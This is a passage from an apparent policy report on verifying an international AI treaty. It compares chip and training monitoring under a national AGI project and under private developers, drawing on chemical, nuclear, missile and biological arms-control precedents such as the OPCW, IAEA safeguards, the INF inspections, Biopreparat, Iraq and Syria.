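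Monitoring the chip factories would be the most useful response to either problem. The draft agreement would have monitors track new chips from fabrication to installation and halt AI chip production wherever they could not do so. It would also allow a cap on annual production, so that no country could build up a large reserve and then withdraw. Monitors who knew how many chips each factory had produced could compare that total with the declarations, whoever owned the data centres.

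### What a single owner would change

One developer would have one set of records, which would make the declared chips easier to check. Five companies may use different software, count operations differently and arrange their chips differently. A monitor using power signatures would have to read each company's code, record its power patterns, and repeat both steps after every major change. A merged project could use one format for its records and one baseline for each type of job, although combining the companies' systems might take years.

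The drawback of a single project that owns its computing power is that a monitor would have nothing to compare the project's records with. A developer that rents computing power from a cloud company leaves traces in that company's records as well as its own. Baker and colleagues propose using this overlap to decide who is to blame for a violation. Cloud companies and host governments would have to report suspicious activity, and a failure to report would suggest that they were involved. With a single owner, no second company could make such a report.

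Most of the methods above check training. It is much harder to check how people use a finished model, because anyone with a copy of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can run it elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising solution is to keep the weights in a few very secure data centres and monitor those closely. A state project that guarded its models like weapons designs, under one security regime, would be better placed to do this than companies that run their models in many data centres to serve customers. The treaty partner would still need proof that no copies of the weights had left. Security against foreign spies would not provide that proof, because the state itself would be the party most able to remove them.

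A single set of rules could also simplify inspections, because the two governments would have to agree only once on which devices inspectors could bring, which rooms they could enter and how they would protect unrelated secrets. With several companies, lawyers might negotiate these terms separately for each one. But a restrictive rule at a national project would apply to all of the country's frontier work, whereas an uncooperative company could restrict inspections only at its own sites.

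It is harder to judge whether having a single project would make staff easier to monitor. The draft agreement estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research it would restrict. Under the agreement, monitors would interview these people, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. If they all worked for one project, monitors could start with its staff list and look for people who had left without an obvious new job.

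However, fewer people outside the project would know enough to report a breach. Frontier developers now hire from one another, rent equipment from other companies and employ outside contractors. In a single state project, an employee who raised concerns might lose a security clearance and have no other employer in the field. Baker and colleagues say that the value of a whistleblower program depends on the number of accomplices and their loyalty, and a state project could have fewer accomplices who are more loyal.

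The chance that someone reports a forbidden run depends heavily on how many people know about it and how likely each is to report it. In a rough calculation with invented numbers, if 500 people know and each has an independent 0.5% chance of reporting the run, the chance that at least one does is about 92%. That falls to about 39% if only 100 people know, or if all 500 know but each is five times less likely to report. Real employees influence one another, so their chances are not independent, and a loyal team might keep the secret far better than the calculation suggests.

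Scher and Thiergart would encourage reports by offering whistleblowers asylum abroad, channels that can withstand intense state surveillance, and interviews in neutral places with guarantees of safety. These measures could apply to both private and state employees. They would matter more for state employees, whose employer could also control their passports, but governments would find them much harder to accept when the secrets were their own.

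## How chemical and nuclear inspectors check private industry

Scattered sites, trade secrets and undeclared stocks are old problems for arms control. Inspectors have worked on private property under chemical, nuclear and missile treaties for decades, and their experience is the best available test of whether companies are harder to verify than governments. Negotiators tried to write similar rules for biological weapons but failed.

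### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect on 29 April 1997, forbids states to make or keep toxic chemicals as weapons. It does not ban all the ingredients, because many have ordinary uses. Phosgene killed thousands of soldiers in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics. Thiodiglycol can be made into mustard gas in one chemical step and is also used in inks. The treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), therefore has to check what companies do with chemicals they may legally own.

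The treaty lists the chemicals of most concern in three schedules, based on how useful each chemical is for weapons and how much industry needs it (*Background document prepared by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, 2025). A company must declare its activities once it handles more than a set amount in a year.

| Category | Typical contents | Example | What triggers a declaration |
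|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Weapons agents with little or no peaceful use | Sarin, ricin | Almost any production. The whole country may hold no more than one tonne |
| Schedule 2 | Weapons ingredients with some legitimate uses | Thiodiglycol | One tonne for most, much less for the most toxic |
| Schedule 3 | Weapons ingredients that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene | 30 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Most carbon compounds | Many pesticides and drug ingredients | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |

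The last row covers plants that make harmless compounds because they may have the equipment to make nerve agents. The limit is lower for compounds containing phosphorus or fluorine because sarin contains both.

Governments owe these declarations to the OPCW and use domestic law to collect the information from companies. In Britain, for example, the law obliges companies, universities and individuals who work with certain toxic chemicals to supply information and admit inspectors, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). One office in the ministry deals with about 350 organisations a year. It reports to the OPCW what they expect to do with scheduled chemicals before each year starts, and what they did within 90 days of the year's end. The OPCW then picks sites and sends inspectors to check them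 against the declarations.

Belfield expects rules for frontier AI to focus on five to ten companies. If a single British office can keep up with 350 organisations, an AI treaty is unlikely to fail because there are too many private developers.

The UK received five routine inspections in 2025. Three were at plants making ordinary organic chemicals, and inspectors took samples at one of them. The other two were at Porton Down, the government's defence laboratory, which has a small facility for Schedule 1 chemicals and another for destroying old weapons. The same inspectorate therefore checked both private and state sites under the same treaty. The ministry reports that every site cooperated and that no issue remained unresolved, though this is the government's own account.

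OPCW inspectors carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, according to the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Of these, 130 were at plants in the table's last row, 49 at Schedule 2 sites, 11 at Schedule 1 sites and 10 at Schedule 3 sites. The organisation planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but the Director-General warned in March that rising costs and poor security in some countries might prevent it from completing the 2026 plan.

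In 2025, 66 British organisations declared large-scale production of ordinary organic chemicals, and inspectors visited three such sites. At that rate, an average producer would wait about 22 years for a visit. An AI treaty could hardly allow such long gaps between inspections, but it would also have far fewer sites to cover.

It is hard to say how much cheating this system prevents. The gravest violations that the OPCW has documented were committed by Syria's armed forces, and the former Syrian authorities also tried to mislead inspectors about the size of their chemical weapons program. The best-known private offender, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, made its sarin before the treaty took effect. This record is consistent with private companies being the lesser danger, but it would not include a well-hidden private violation.

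### Trade secrets

Chemical companies worried that inspectors would carry their secrets to competitors. The OPCW's deputy head told its *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025) that the organisation has a confidentiality policy because its inspections are intrusive. The policy is meant to give inspectors enough information to judge compliance while protecting the rest. The commission exists to settle disputes between states and the OPCW over leaks.

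In practice, most of the protection for trade secrets comes from limiting what inspectors see. A company can cover equipment that has nothing to do with the treaty, and inspectors have to negotiate access to records beyond those that support the declaration. Inspectors can also analyse samples on site with software that can be set to report only matches with a database of chemicals relevant to the treaty, so they do not learn the identity of a valuable new compound that is not in the database.

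The OPCW accepts no liability if one of its staff leaks a secret. The United States dealt with this in its 1998 implementing law, which lets a company sue the American government for damage that foreign inspectors cause, including the loss of trade secrets. An AI company would probably want the same right, but the claims could be much larger, because a stolen model might be worth billions of dollars.

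### Why American companies supported the treaty

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, then the main US chemical trade body, advised negotiators during the 1980s and helped organise trial inspections at members' plants. Its members had little to lose from a ban on chemical weapons, because they did not want to make them and the weapons damaged the industry's reputation. By taking part early, they could also influence details such as the quantities that trigger declarations.

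They had a commercial reason too. The treaty forbids members to trade Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it. If the Senate had rejected the treaty, this ban would have covered trade with American companies, and the association estimated that they could lose up to $600 million in sales a year. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect.

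Even with this support, the United States was slow to implement the treaty. Congress did not pass the implementing law until October 1998, and inspections of American chemical companies did not begin until 2000, three years after the treaty took effect. A rival that signed an AI agreement with the United States could face a similar delay, and AI capabilities change a great deal in three years.

### Warrants, and inspections nobody has requested

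The US Constitution protects companies as well as individuals from unreasonable searches, so a treaty cannot simply give foreign inspectors the right to enter an American factory. Under the 1998 law, officials first ask the owner for consent. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, they ask a judge for an administrative warrant. To get one, they must show that the inspection follows the treaty's ordinary rules for choosing sites, but they do not need evidence that the company did anything wrong.

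A challenge inspection, which follows an accusation, is more difficult. If the owner refuses, officials need a criminal search warrant, which a judge will issue only on probable cause, meaning solid grounds to believe the search will find evidence of a crime. If China relied on an informant's report to accuse an American company of making nerve agents, Chinese officials would be reluctant to identify the informant to an American court, so the judge might have too little evidence to issue the warrant.

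A state project has an advantage here, because a government that owned a data centre could admit inspectors without asking a judge. But it could also refuse them for its own reasons, and the same 1998 law already lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.

No country has ever requested a challenge inspection, as the OPCW confirmed in October 2025, so nobody knows how American judges would handle one. Under the treaty, the host must accept the inspection unless three quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote against the request. Successive review conferences have told the OPCW's staff to stay ready (OPCW, 2025), and the staff hold regular exercises.

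Members have made no requests even when they distrusted each other. The United States accused Iran of violations for years without using the procedure. A state that demands an inspection and finds nothing looks foolish, and it may face a demand in return. The parties to an AI treaty would probably be just as hesitant, so the treaty would have to rely mainly on routine monitoring.

### Counting nuclear material

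Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons have to sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agreement covers all nuclear material in peaceful use on the country's territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere, whoever owns it. Japan's agreement stayed the same in 2012 when a state-backed fund took control of Tokyo Electric Power, the owner of the damaged Fukushima reactors.

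Every government has to run its own accounting system for nuclear material. Plant operators measure their uranium and plutonium and send the figures to a national authority, which passes them on to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). IAEA inspectors then check the figures independently by examining records, measuring samples, inspecting seals and reviewing camera footage.

The central calculation is the material balance. Over a given period, the amount unaccounted for is:

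unaccounted for = starting stock + material received − material shipped − final stock

A plutonium plant that starts with 50 kilograms, receives 200 and ships 190 should have 60 left. If inspectors measure 57, then 3 kilograms are unaccounted for. That difference needs an explanation if the measurement error is normally about half a kilogram, but it may be only measurement error if errors of 3 kilograms are common.

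The IAEA uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as the rough amount with which a country could make a bomb. A plant that handled eight tonnes a year and measured it to within 1% could be wrong by 80 kilograms, ten times that amount. Large plants therefore need cameras, seals and more frequent material balances, whoever owns them. Compute accounting is also imprecise when legitimate training runs repeat calculations.

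In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. By 30 June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force (IAEA 2025). Of these, 144 had also accepted an additional protocol, which lets inspectors visit more places and ask about more activities. The agency developed the protocol after discovering that Iraq had worked on a bomb in undeclared buildings, some at sites that inspectors visited regularly.

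The more serious failures have involved governments rather than reluctant private owners. According to an EU statement to the agency's board, inspectors could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material previously declared at several Iranian facilities. The state owns those facilities, but the inspections failed mainly because Israel and the United States had bombed some of the sites in June 2025 and Iran had then restricted access.

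The nuclear example has a large limitation as a model for AI because comprehensive safeguards do not apply to the United States and China, which are recognised nuclear weapon states. Each has a voluntary agreement that lets the IAEA choose which of the civilian facilities offered by the government to inspect. The rule that ownership does not matter has therefore worked mainly in countries that had already agreed not to have nuclear weapons. The United States and China do both accept OPCW inspections of their chemical companies, so the chemical treaty is better evidence of what they might agree to on AI.

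### A Soviet team in Utah

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 comes closest to a direct comparison because it put resident inspectors at one state-owned plant and one private plant. Each side could station up to 30 people around the clock at a former production or assembly site in the other's country, according to the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA). The Americans went to the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant in Russia, which had produced the banned SS-20 missile. The Soviets went to the Hercules company's Plant No. 1 in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II.

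Soviet officials chose the Hercules plant for monitoring. An official American history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists calls the right to monitor a private plant continuously extraordinary. It says that General Roland Lajoie, the head of the US inspection agency, thanked Hercules for its cooperation "after a difficult start". The Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* says that state and city representatives, journalists and local people welcomed the first 22 Soviet inspectors when they landed in Salt Lake City on 2 July 1988.

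The inspectors' work was fairly simple. Accompanied by American escorts, they watched the traffic leaving the plant, patrolled the fence and inspected vehicles that carried missile stages. The Americans needed some practice at protecting everything the treaty didn't cover. Lajoie complained in 1988 that early rehearsals at American installations had put too many security people too close to the visitors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Teams Ready to Monitor Soviet INF Compliance*.

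The Americans at Votkinsk had a harder job, because the plant was still assembling a permitted missile, the SS-25, and US officials feared that an SS-20 might leave inside an SS-25's canister. According to the Federation of American Scientists history, inspectors could pick a canister at random and have it opened, up to eight times a year. They also had CargoScan, an X-ray system for imaging the railcars. The two sides disagreed over it in early 1990, and the Americans began using it only after agreeing to changes that met Soviet concerns without reducing what the treaty allowed it to do.

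The worse dispute was at the state plant. This is weak evidence that state ownership caused it, because Votkinsk was still making missiles, whereas Hercules had stopped producing Pershing motors in June 1987. Hercules also had a strong incentive to cooperate because the US government was its main customer for missile motors. The leading AI companies have millions of other customers and would be freer to refuse.

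The Magna case shows that an American company could host inspectors from the country's main military rival without disaster. The arrangement lasted almost 13 years, until the treaty's inspection rights expired on 31 May 2001.

### How the biological protocol failed

Two months later, the United States rejected a plan to inspect biological facilities. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned germ weapons but created no inspectors. From 1995, a group of member states worked on a protocol that would add declarations, site visits and investigations of suspected violations.

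The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group on 25 July 2001 that the United States could not support the draft protocol. He objected that it would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and would "put national security and confidential business information at risk" (Mahley 2001, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*). Years later he added that the United States had been worried that many governments treated the Chemical Weapons Convention as the model for the protocol (Dando and Whitby 2024).

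Mahley had other complaints besides the danger to business information. According to the Arms Control Association, he thought inspections of suspicious facilities abroad had almost no chance of finding anything useful, because a country could hide its work in places it had no duty to declare. He also thought the draft gave too little protection to American biodefence programs, and he accused other countries of using the talks to weaken export controls.

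Drug companies shared the concern about secrets. Their main American lobby, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, opposed routine visits to plants that were under no suspicion, and Pfizer's experience of hosting Russian visitors in the 1990s had not reassured the industry. Drug companies' interests differed from those of chemical manufacturers because a drug's value can depend on a strain or process that an expert visitor might recognise, and because companies did not face a threat of lost trade under the protocol comparable to the one under the chemical treaty.

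The government also had its own secrets to protect. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that the United States had secretly built a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from commercially available equipment, to test whether someone could do so unnoticed. The CIA had also tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials called this work defensive, but it would have been awkward to explain to inspectors. Nationalising the drug companies would not have removed this objection to inspections, because these programs already belonged to the government.

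In *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001) called the American decision a huge mistake based on illogical assessments. Others think the talks would have failed anyway because some countries mainly wanted to relax export controls. It is unclear which American objection mattered most, but the case is weak evidence that private ownership alone makes a technology impossible to verify.

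### What AI has in common with each case

AI resembles a different case depending on what an agreement would limit.

| Regime | What AI shares with it | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical industry | Private sites, many legitimate uses, and quantities that could trigger declarations | A cap on training would restrict the companies' main product |
| Nuclear safeguards | Specialised items from a few suppliers, which monitors can count | A finished computation leaves no stock to measure |
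| Missile plants | Large, fixed sites that resident inspectors could watch | A model can leave through a cable |
| Biological facilities | The same equipment does permitted and forbidden work, and the product is easy to copy | Training a leading model still takes thousands of chips |

The system used for chemicals, with declarations above a numerical threshold, a national office that collects them and inspectors who check a sample, would suit large training runs. Winning industry support would be harder, because the chemical companies supported a ban on something they did not sell, while AI companies would be accepting a limit on the work that makes them money. They might lobby against it unless refusing cost them more than accepting. The treaty's trade ban suggests one way to raise the cost of refusing. Belfield's proposed ban on chip imports works on the same principle, though it would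 barely affect American companies.

The timing of inspections would also have to change for AI. A Schedule 2 site gets at least 48 hours' notice of a routine inspection, and most other chemical plants get five days. That much notice may be acceptable at a chemical plant, where traces can survive a hurried clean-up. But an AI developer could stop a training run and delete its records in minutes, which is another reason to have monitors already on site.

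Nuclear accounting works better for tracking chips than for tracking the computation they perform. Inspectors at a power reactor count fuel assemblies one by one, and monitors could count chips by serial number in much the same way. Computation is more like the plutonium solution in a processing plant, which inspectors can measure only with some error. Computation is also harder to check, because inspectors can measure the plutonium that remains at the end of the year, but after a training run they have only the records from the chips and the operator.

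Portal monitoring worked because missiles are too large to hide. Inspectors could watch a data centre's gates in the same way to make sure that chips did not leave. They could not stop a model from leaving this way, because it would fit on a handful of portable drives, but they could limit the speed of the site's outside connections.

The biological case is the most discouraging precedent for an agreement to control finished models, improvements in training methods or military use of AI. A few people can work with a model once they have a copy, just as a laboratory can grow a large culture from a small sample, and their work may look innocent until late in the process.

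## State weapons programs hidden from treaty partners

The Biological Weapons Convention's lack of inspectors suited the Soviet Union, which was already violating the treaty's most important provisions when it signed in April 1972, according to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. The violations continued for about 20 years. Western intelligence agencies thought the program was a tenth of its real size, even though the Soviet state owned all the laboratories and employed all the scientists. State control did not make this program easy for outsiders to see into.

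### Biopreparat

Between 1969 and 1971, Soviet leaders decided to rebuild an older germ weapons program around modern biotechnology. Zilinskas attributes much of this to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo and feared that Soviet biology was falling far behind the West's. Ovchinnikov reportedly said that the Communist Party would never pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The quotation may not be genuine, but several former weapons scientists thought he cared little about weapons and used weapons work to gain money and influence.

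Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, a state organisation that posed as a civilian drug business. Wright (2001), in *Vladimir Pasechnik*, describes a network of secret laboratories behind it, with several thousand scientists and technicians. Alibek (1998), Biopreparat's former deputy head, told Congress in *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations* that it employed more than half of the weapons program's staff. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that nearly 50 institutes and factories worked on biological weapons under the names of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture. The Ministry of Defence had five more sites.

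Because the Soviet government owned every institute, it could easily put biological weapons work in an agricultural laboratory. It didn't have to persuade a private owner or explain the cost to shareholders, and no newspaper would ask what the building was for. It also hid the program from most of its own officials. The program had a higher classification than nuclear weapons because it was illegal, and even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn about decisions at the top. Between 1990 and 1993, American researchers interviewed former senior Soviet planners about military strategy. Zilinskas notes that the word "biological" appears nowhere in the two volumes of results.

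The Soviet Union had the single chain of command that supporters of a national AGI project want, but so few Soviet officials knew about the country's germ weapons that a Soviet diplomat could probably have denied in good faith that the weapons existed.

In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. American officials suspected a treaty violation, but they had no right to inspect the laboratory, and the Soviet explanation lasted for more than a decade.

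Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, exposed the program when he defected to Britain in 1989. He revealed that it was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Alibek defected three years later and provided more details.

If Biopreparat employed 5,000 people for 15 years before Pasechnik defected, it had one revealing defection in 75,000 person-years of work. A single event is a poor basis for a rate, and Soviet citizens could hardly travel abroad, whereas Americans in a state AGI project would find it much easier to leave or talk to a journalist. But the figure suggests that parties to an AI agreement should not assume that a large staff will quickly expose a violation.

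The United States ended its own germ weapons program much more openly. President Richard Nixon announced the decision in November 1969, and journalists watched the destruction of the stocks. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation toured former weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, but its leader complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the American program was continuing, and Soviet officials claimed that Washington had moved the forbidden projects into universities and private companies. Private firms may therefore not reassure a rival as much as some people expect. A government that hides weapons in supposedly civilian laboratories will easily imagine others doing the same, and a private laboratory is a plausible hiding place.

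### The visits of 1991 to 1994

American and British leaders raised Pasechnik's claims with Mikhail Gorbachev privately. Until the failed coup of August 1991, he replied only that he would look into the matter, according to The Spectator (1993). A joint American and British team toured four Biopreparat sites in 1991. CounterVortex's *Biopreparat*, a weak source, says the team found cleaned-up laboratories and met denials from Soviet officials.

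Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the program had violated the convention, and in April he ordered an end to it. In a joint statement with the United States and Britain that September, Russia said it had ended offensive research, closed its test site and halved the staff of its military biological programs, according to an American account on the website of the Federation of American Scientists.

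Russia promised unlimited access at any time to its non-military biological sites. For military sites, the three governments agreed only to set up working groups to consider reciprocal visits, on condition that visitors respected confidential information (Los Angeles Times, 1992). The working groups would also examine buildings and equipment in all three countries for capacity that did not fit a site's stated purpose, according to the text of the statement published by the Federation of American Scientists.

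A minister told the UK Parliament in 1999 that American and British officials had visited four Russian facilities in October 1993 and January 1994. In early 1994, Russian officials made return visits, including to plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. One, in Indiana, was a wartime Army germ weapons factory that Pfizer had taken over to make antibiotics. Russia's military laboratories, however, stayed closed, and Zilinskas reports that outsiders still could not enter them in 2016.

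Little of this reached the public. In April 1994 a defence minister told the UK Parliament that he could not describe what Britain had learned about Russia's germ warfare research, because the agreement allowed only confidential exchanges. Confidentiality made the visits easier for Russia to accept, but it also kept Russian citizens from using the findings to pressure their government.

According to the encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*, David Kelly, a British expert who took part in the visits, considered the process an achievement because it provided evidence of Soviet violations. But he thought it "failed dramatically" because Russia never fully accounted for the violations. Another encyclopedia article, *Soviet biological weapons program*, cites historians who believe that Yeltsin's order was not obeyed. Since Vladimir Putin became president, senior officials have again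 claimed that the program was only defensive, and its official documents remain secret.

Yeltsin's order is a reason for caution about relying on a state project's power to stop. Although he was the head of state, the program was illegal, and the state employed everyone in it, foreign governments could not confirm that the military had obeyed him.

### Iraq's undeclared buildings

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and later accepted IAEA inspections. Its main nuclear centre was at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Inspectors came about twice a year, checked the places where Iraq had declared nuclear material, and found it where it should be. Elsewhere at Tuwaitha, and at sites Iraq had never declared, scientists were working on uranium enrichment for a bomb.

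The Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission both dealt with the inspectors and employed many of the weapons scientists, so it knew which buildings the inspectors would see. No independent regulator or private owner had a reason to tell the inspectors about the other buildings.

Inspections of the declared material worked quite well. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, its leaders began a rushed plan to turn safeguarded reactor fuel into a weapon. IAEA inspectors visited that November and accounted for all the fuel. Allied bombing ended the plan a few weeks later.

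Spies and satellites had also missed most of the program. The United States began the air war in January 1991 with two Iraqi nuclear sites on its target list, and inspectors later identified more than 20. The inspectors could find these sites because Iraq had lost the war and the UN Security Council had demanded access to almost anywhere in the country. Even so, in June 1991, Iraqi guards fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing trucks loaded with enrichment equipment. In September, inspectors found records of the bomb program in a Baghdad building, and Iraqi officials trapped the inspectors in the car park for four days.

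Private European companies sold Iraq machine tools and other equipment that helped it build its weapons program, sometimes without asking many questions. They kept orders and invoices that Iraq could not destroy, which later helped inspectors understand the program. A secret AI program that bought its equipment abroad would leave similar records.

The Additional Protocol of 1997 was the lasting response. It requires a state to declare nuclear-related research and the factories that make certain nuclear equipment, and it lets inspectors take environmental samples to look for traces of undeclared work. But Iraq accepted broader inspections only after military defeat, and a country can still decline to sign the protocol.

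An AI treaty that gave inspectors full access to a national AGI project but no access anywhere else would have the same weakness as the early inspections at Tuwaitha.

### Syria before and after Assad

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburbs of Ghouta killed at least 1,144 people, by a count in Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*. Under a deal between the United States and Russia, President Bashar al-Assad's government had to declare and give up its whole chemical arsenal. Inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities it declared. The declared chemicals left the country in 2014, and other states finished destroying them, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

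Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was incomplete. Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) reported that Syria had amended it 17 times by 2021 and that 20 questions were still open. In April of that year the treaty's members suspended some of Syria's rights, the first time they had done this to a member. Syria responded by cooperating even less and refused a visa to the lead expert on the team checking its declaration.

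Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors in. Syria had declared 26 locations, but the inspectors had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved in chemical weapons work. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared munitions, including bombs and rockets, along with thousands of pages of documents. Some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta, according to UN News' *Syria*.

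Syria corrected its declaration in June to add another production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents. In August, inspectors confirmed that the stored weapons matched the new declaration and watched 42 bombs being destroyed. The Security Council heard this account on 3 September, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). Syria also regained its suspended rights in July. The New Arab's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons program recovered* reports that the authorities had detained 18 suspects, including former major generals.

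Syria is the closest this history comes to a controlled comparison. The treaty, the international inspection organisation and state control of the sites all stayed the same when Assad's government was replaced. The main change was that the new leaders, unlike the old ones, wanted the weapons found. State control let each government impose its preference on soldiers, archives and scientists. Assad's government could silence people who knew about the weapons, and its successor could hand over more than 100,000 pages of records, a figure the Syrian minister Raed al-Saleh gave in November.

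The new government also had an interest in blaming the old one, and Russia, Assad's former ally, disputes some of the findings. The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026) quotes Russia's UN ambassador as having "reasonable doubts" about them. He also accused the OPCW's staff of dragging out the work for more than a decade. But inspectors have found weapons, and approved laboratories have detected a chemical warfare agent in samples from buried barrels, so the evidence does not rest only on the new government's word.

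The work has been slow despite cooperation. Inspectors visited a little over 20 sites between March 2025 and May 2026, and at that pace the remaining sites would take about six more years. Security threats forced them to leave the country for several weeks in spring 2026. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after Syria had reported them, and the army opened an investigation. After Assad fell, Israel bombed known stocks to keep them from radicals, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*. The bombing may also have destroyed evidence that inspectors could have used.

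The OPCW's new head said that her staff had identified further suspected production equipment in early November, Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic edition reported. On 26 November the Syrian state news agency announced that a first chemical rocket had been destroyed under the inspectors' supervision (Shatta (2026), in *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*).

### A radar in the wrong place

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences against nuclear missiles. It required new early-warning radars to stand at the edge of each country's territory and face outward, so that neither superpower could disguise part of a national missile defence as a warning system. In 1983, American satellites detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory.

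Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking objects in space. Outsiders could not easily disprove this, because the Soviets controlled the site and the missing proof was in military plans. In 1987 they let three members of Congress walk through the unfinished building, but the dispute continued. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted in October 1989 that the radar was an open violation, and the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it. The military appears to have chosen the site largely because building further north would have cost more.

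Satellites detected the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk before it was finished, which supports the argument that a large state project is easy to see. But the Soviet Union took six more years to admit that the radar violated the ABM Treaty, and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze said that the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. Similarly, if satellites photographed an undeclared data centre, a forbidden training run there might finish before the dispute over the centre's purpose was settled.

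### South Africa and Libya

South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons in the 1980s, before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and promised not to build them. President F. W. de Klerk ended the program after taking office in 1989. The government dismantled the weapons and joined the treaty in July 1991, but did not disclose that they had existed until de Klerk told parliament in March 1993.

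The IAEA then had the difficult task of determining whether South Africa had kept any weapons or bomb material. State control helped a great deal, because a few state bodies had done almost all the work and had kept operating records from the enrichment plant. The government also let inspectors visit sites they asked to see. Inspectors calculated how much material the plant could have produced and found it consistent with the declared stock. They found no sign that the program was continuing, although the government had destroyed the weapon designs before admitting the program existed.

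This is the best evidence for the claim that a single national AGI project would make a good treaty partner. A government that wanted to convince inspectors could give them access to staff, sites and years of records, and no private owners could object. A national AGI project could offer something similar if it kept logs of its training runs from the start, including those before any treaty.

De Klerk's government was open about South Africa's nuclear weapons but much less open about Project Coast, its chemical and biological weapons program. Military officers had set up companies that looked like private laboratories to hide the army's role, although South Africa had belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention since 1975. Much of the public evidence came out in 1998, when the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated abuses under apartheid, questioned the program's scientists.

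Libya promised in 1975 not to seek nuclear weapons, but secretly bought enrichment equipment from abroad. In October 2003, during its secret talks with the United States and Britain, officials stopped a ship carrying equipment for the program. In December, Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, announced that he was giving up nuclear and chemical weapons. Within weeks the IAEA was visiting the sites, and American planes were taking the most sensitive equipment to Tennessee.

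Gaddafi's decision opened Libya's whole nuclear program, which would have been harder if several companies had owned it. But his 2004 declaration of chemical weapons to the OPCW was incomplete, and Libya cooperated with inspectors for seven years without correcting it. After rebels overthrew him in 2011, the new authorities reported more stocks, which inspectors confirmed early in 2012.

### The Khan network

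Libya's supplier was a network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment laboratory. He took enrichment designs from his employer in the Netherlands in the 1970s. He later sold nuclear technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through middlemen in Dubai, along with private workshops and engineers in several countries. A Malaysian factory that made parts for Libya said it had thought they were for the oil and gas industry.

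People who distrust private developers can fairly cite A. Q. Khan's network. Its private suppliers spread the work across many countries, and no single government could see more than a part of it. An AI program could use shell companies in the same way to buy chips or rent computing power. But Khan also depended on governments. His designs, expertise and protection came from his position in Pakistan's nuclear weapons program, and all three of his known customers were governments.

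A. Q. Khan confessed on television in February 2004 to supplying nuclear technology to other countries, and Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, pardoned him the next day. The government said that Khan had acted on his own, and it did not let foreign investigators question him directly. Outsiders still disagree about how much senior officers knew. Pakistan blamed a single manager and suffered little for it, although supporters of a national AGI project expect that the state would clearly be responsible for any forbidden act inside one. Pakistan had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the countries Khan supplied were the ones breaking treaty promises.

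Two months later the UN Security Council responded to the failure of private suppliers by adopting Resolution 1540. It requires every state to pass laws against private groups and individuals acquiring weapons of mass destruction, and to control exports of related materials. No similar rule could make Pakistan open its own laboratory to foreign investigators.

### What is missing from the record

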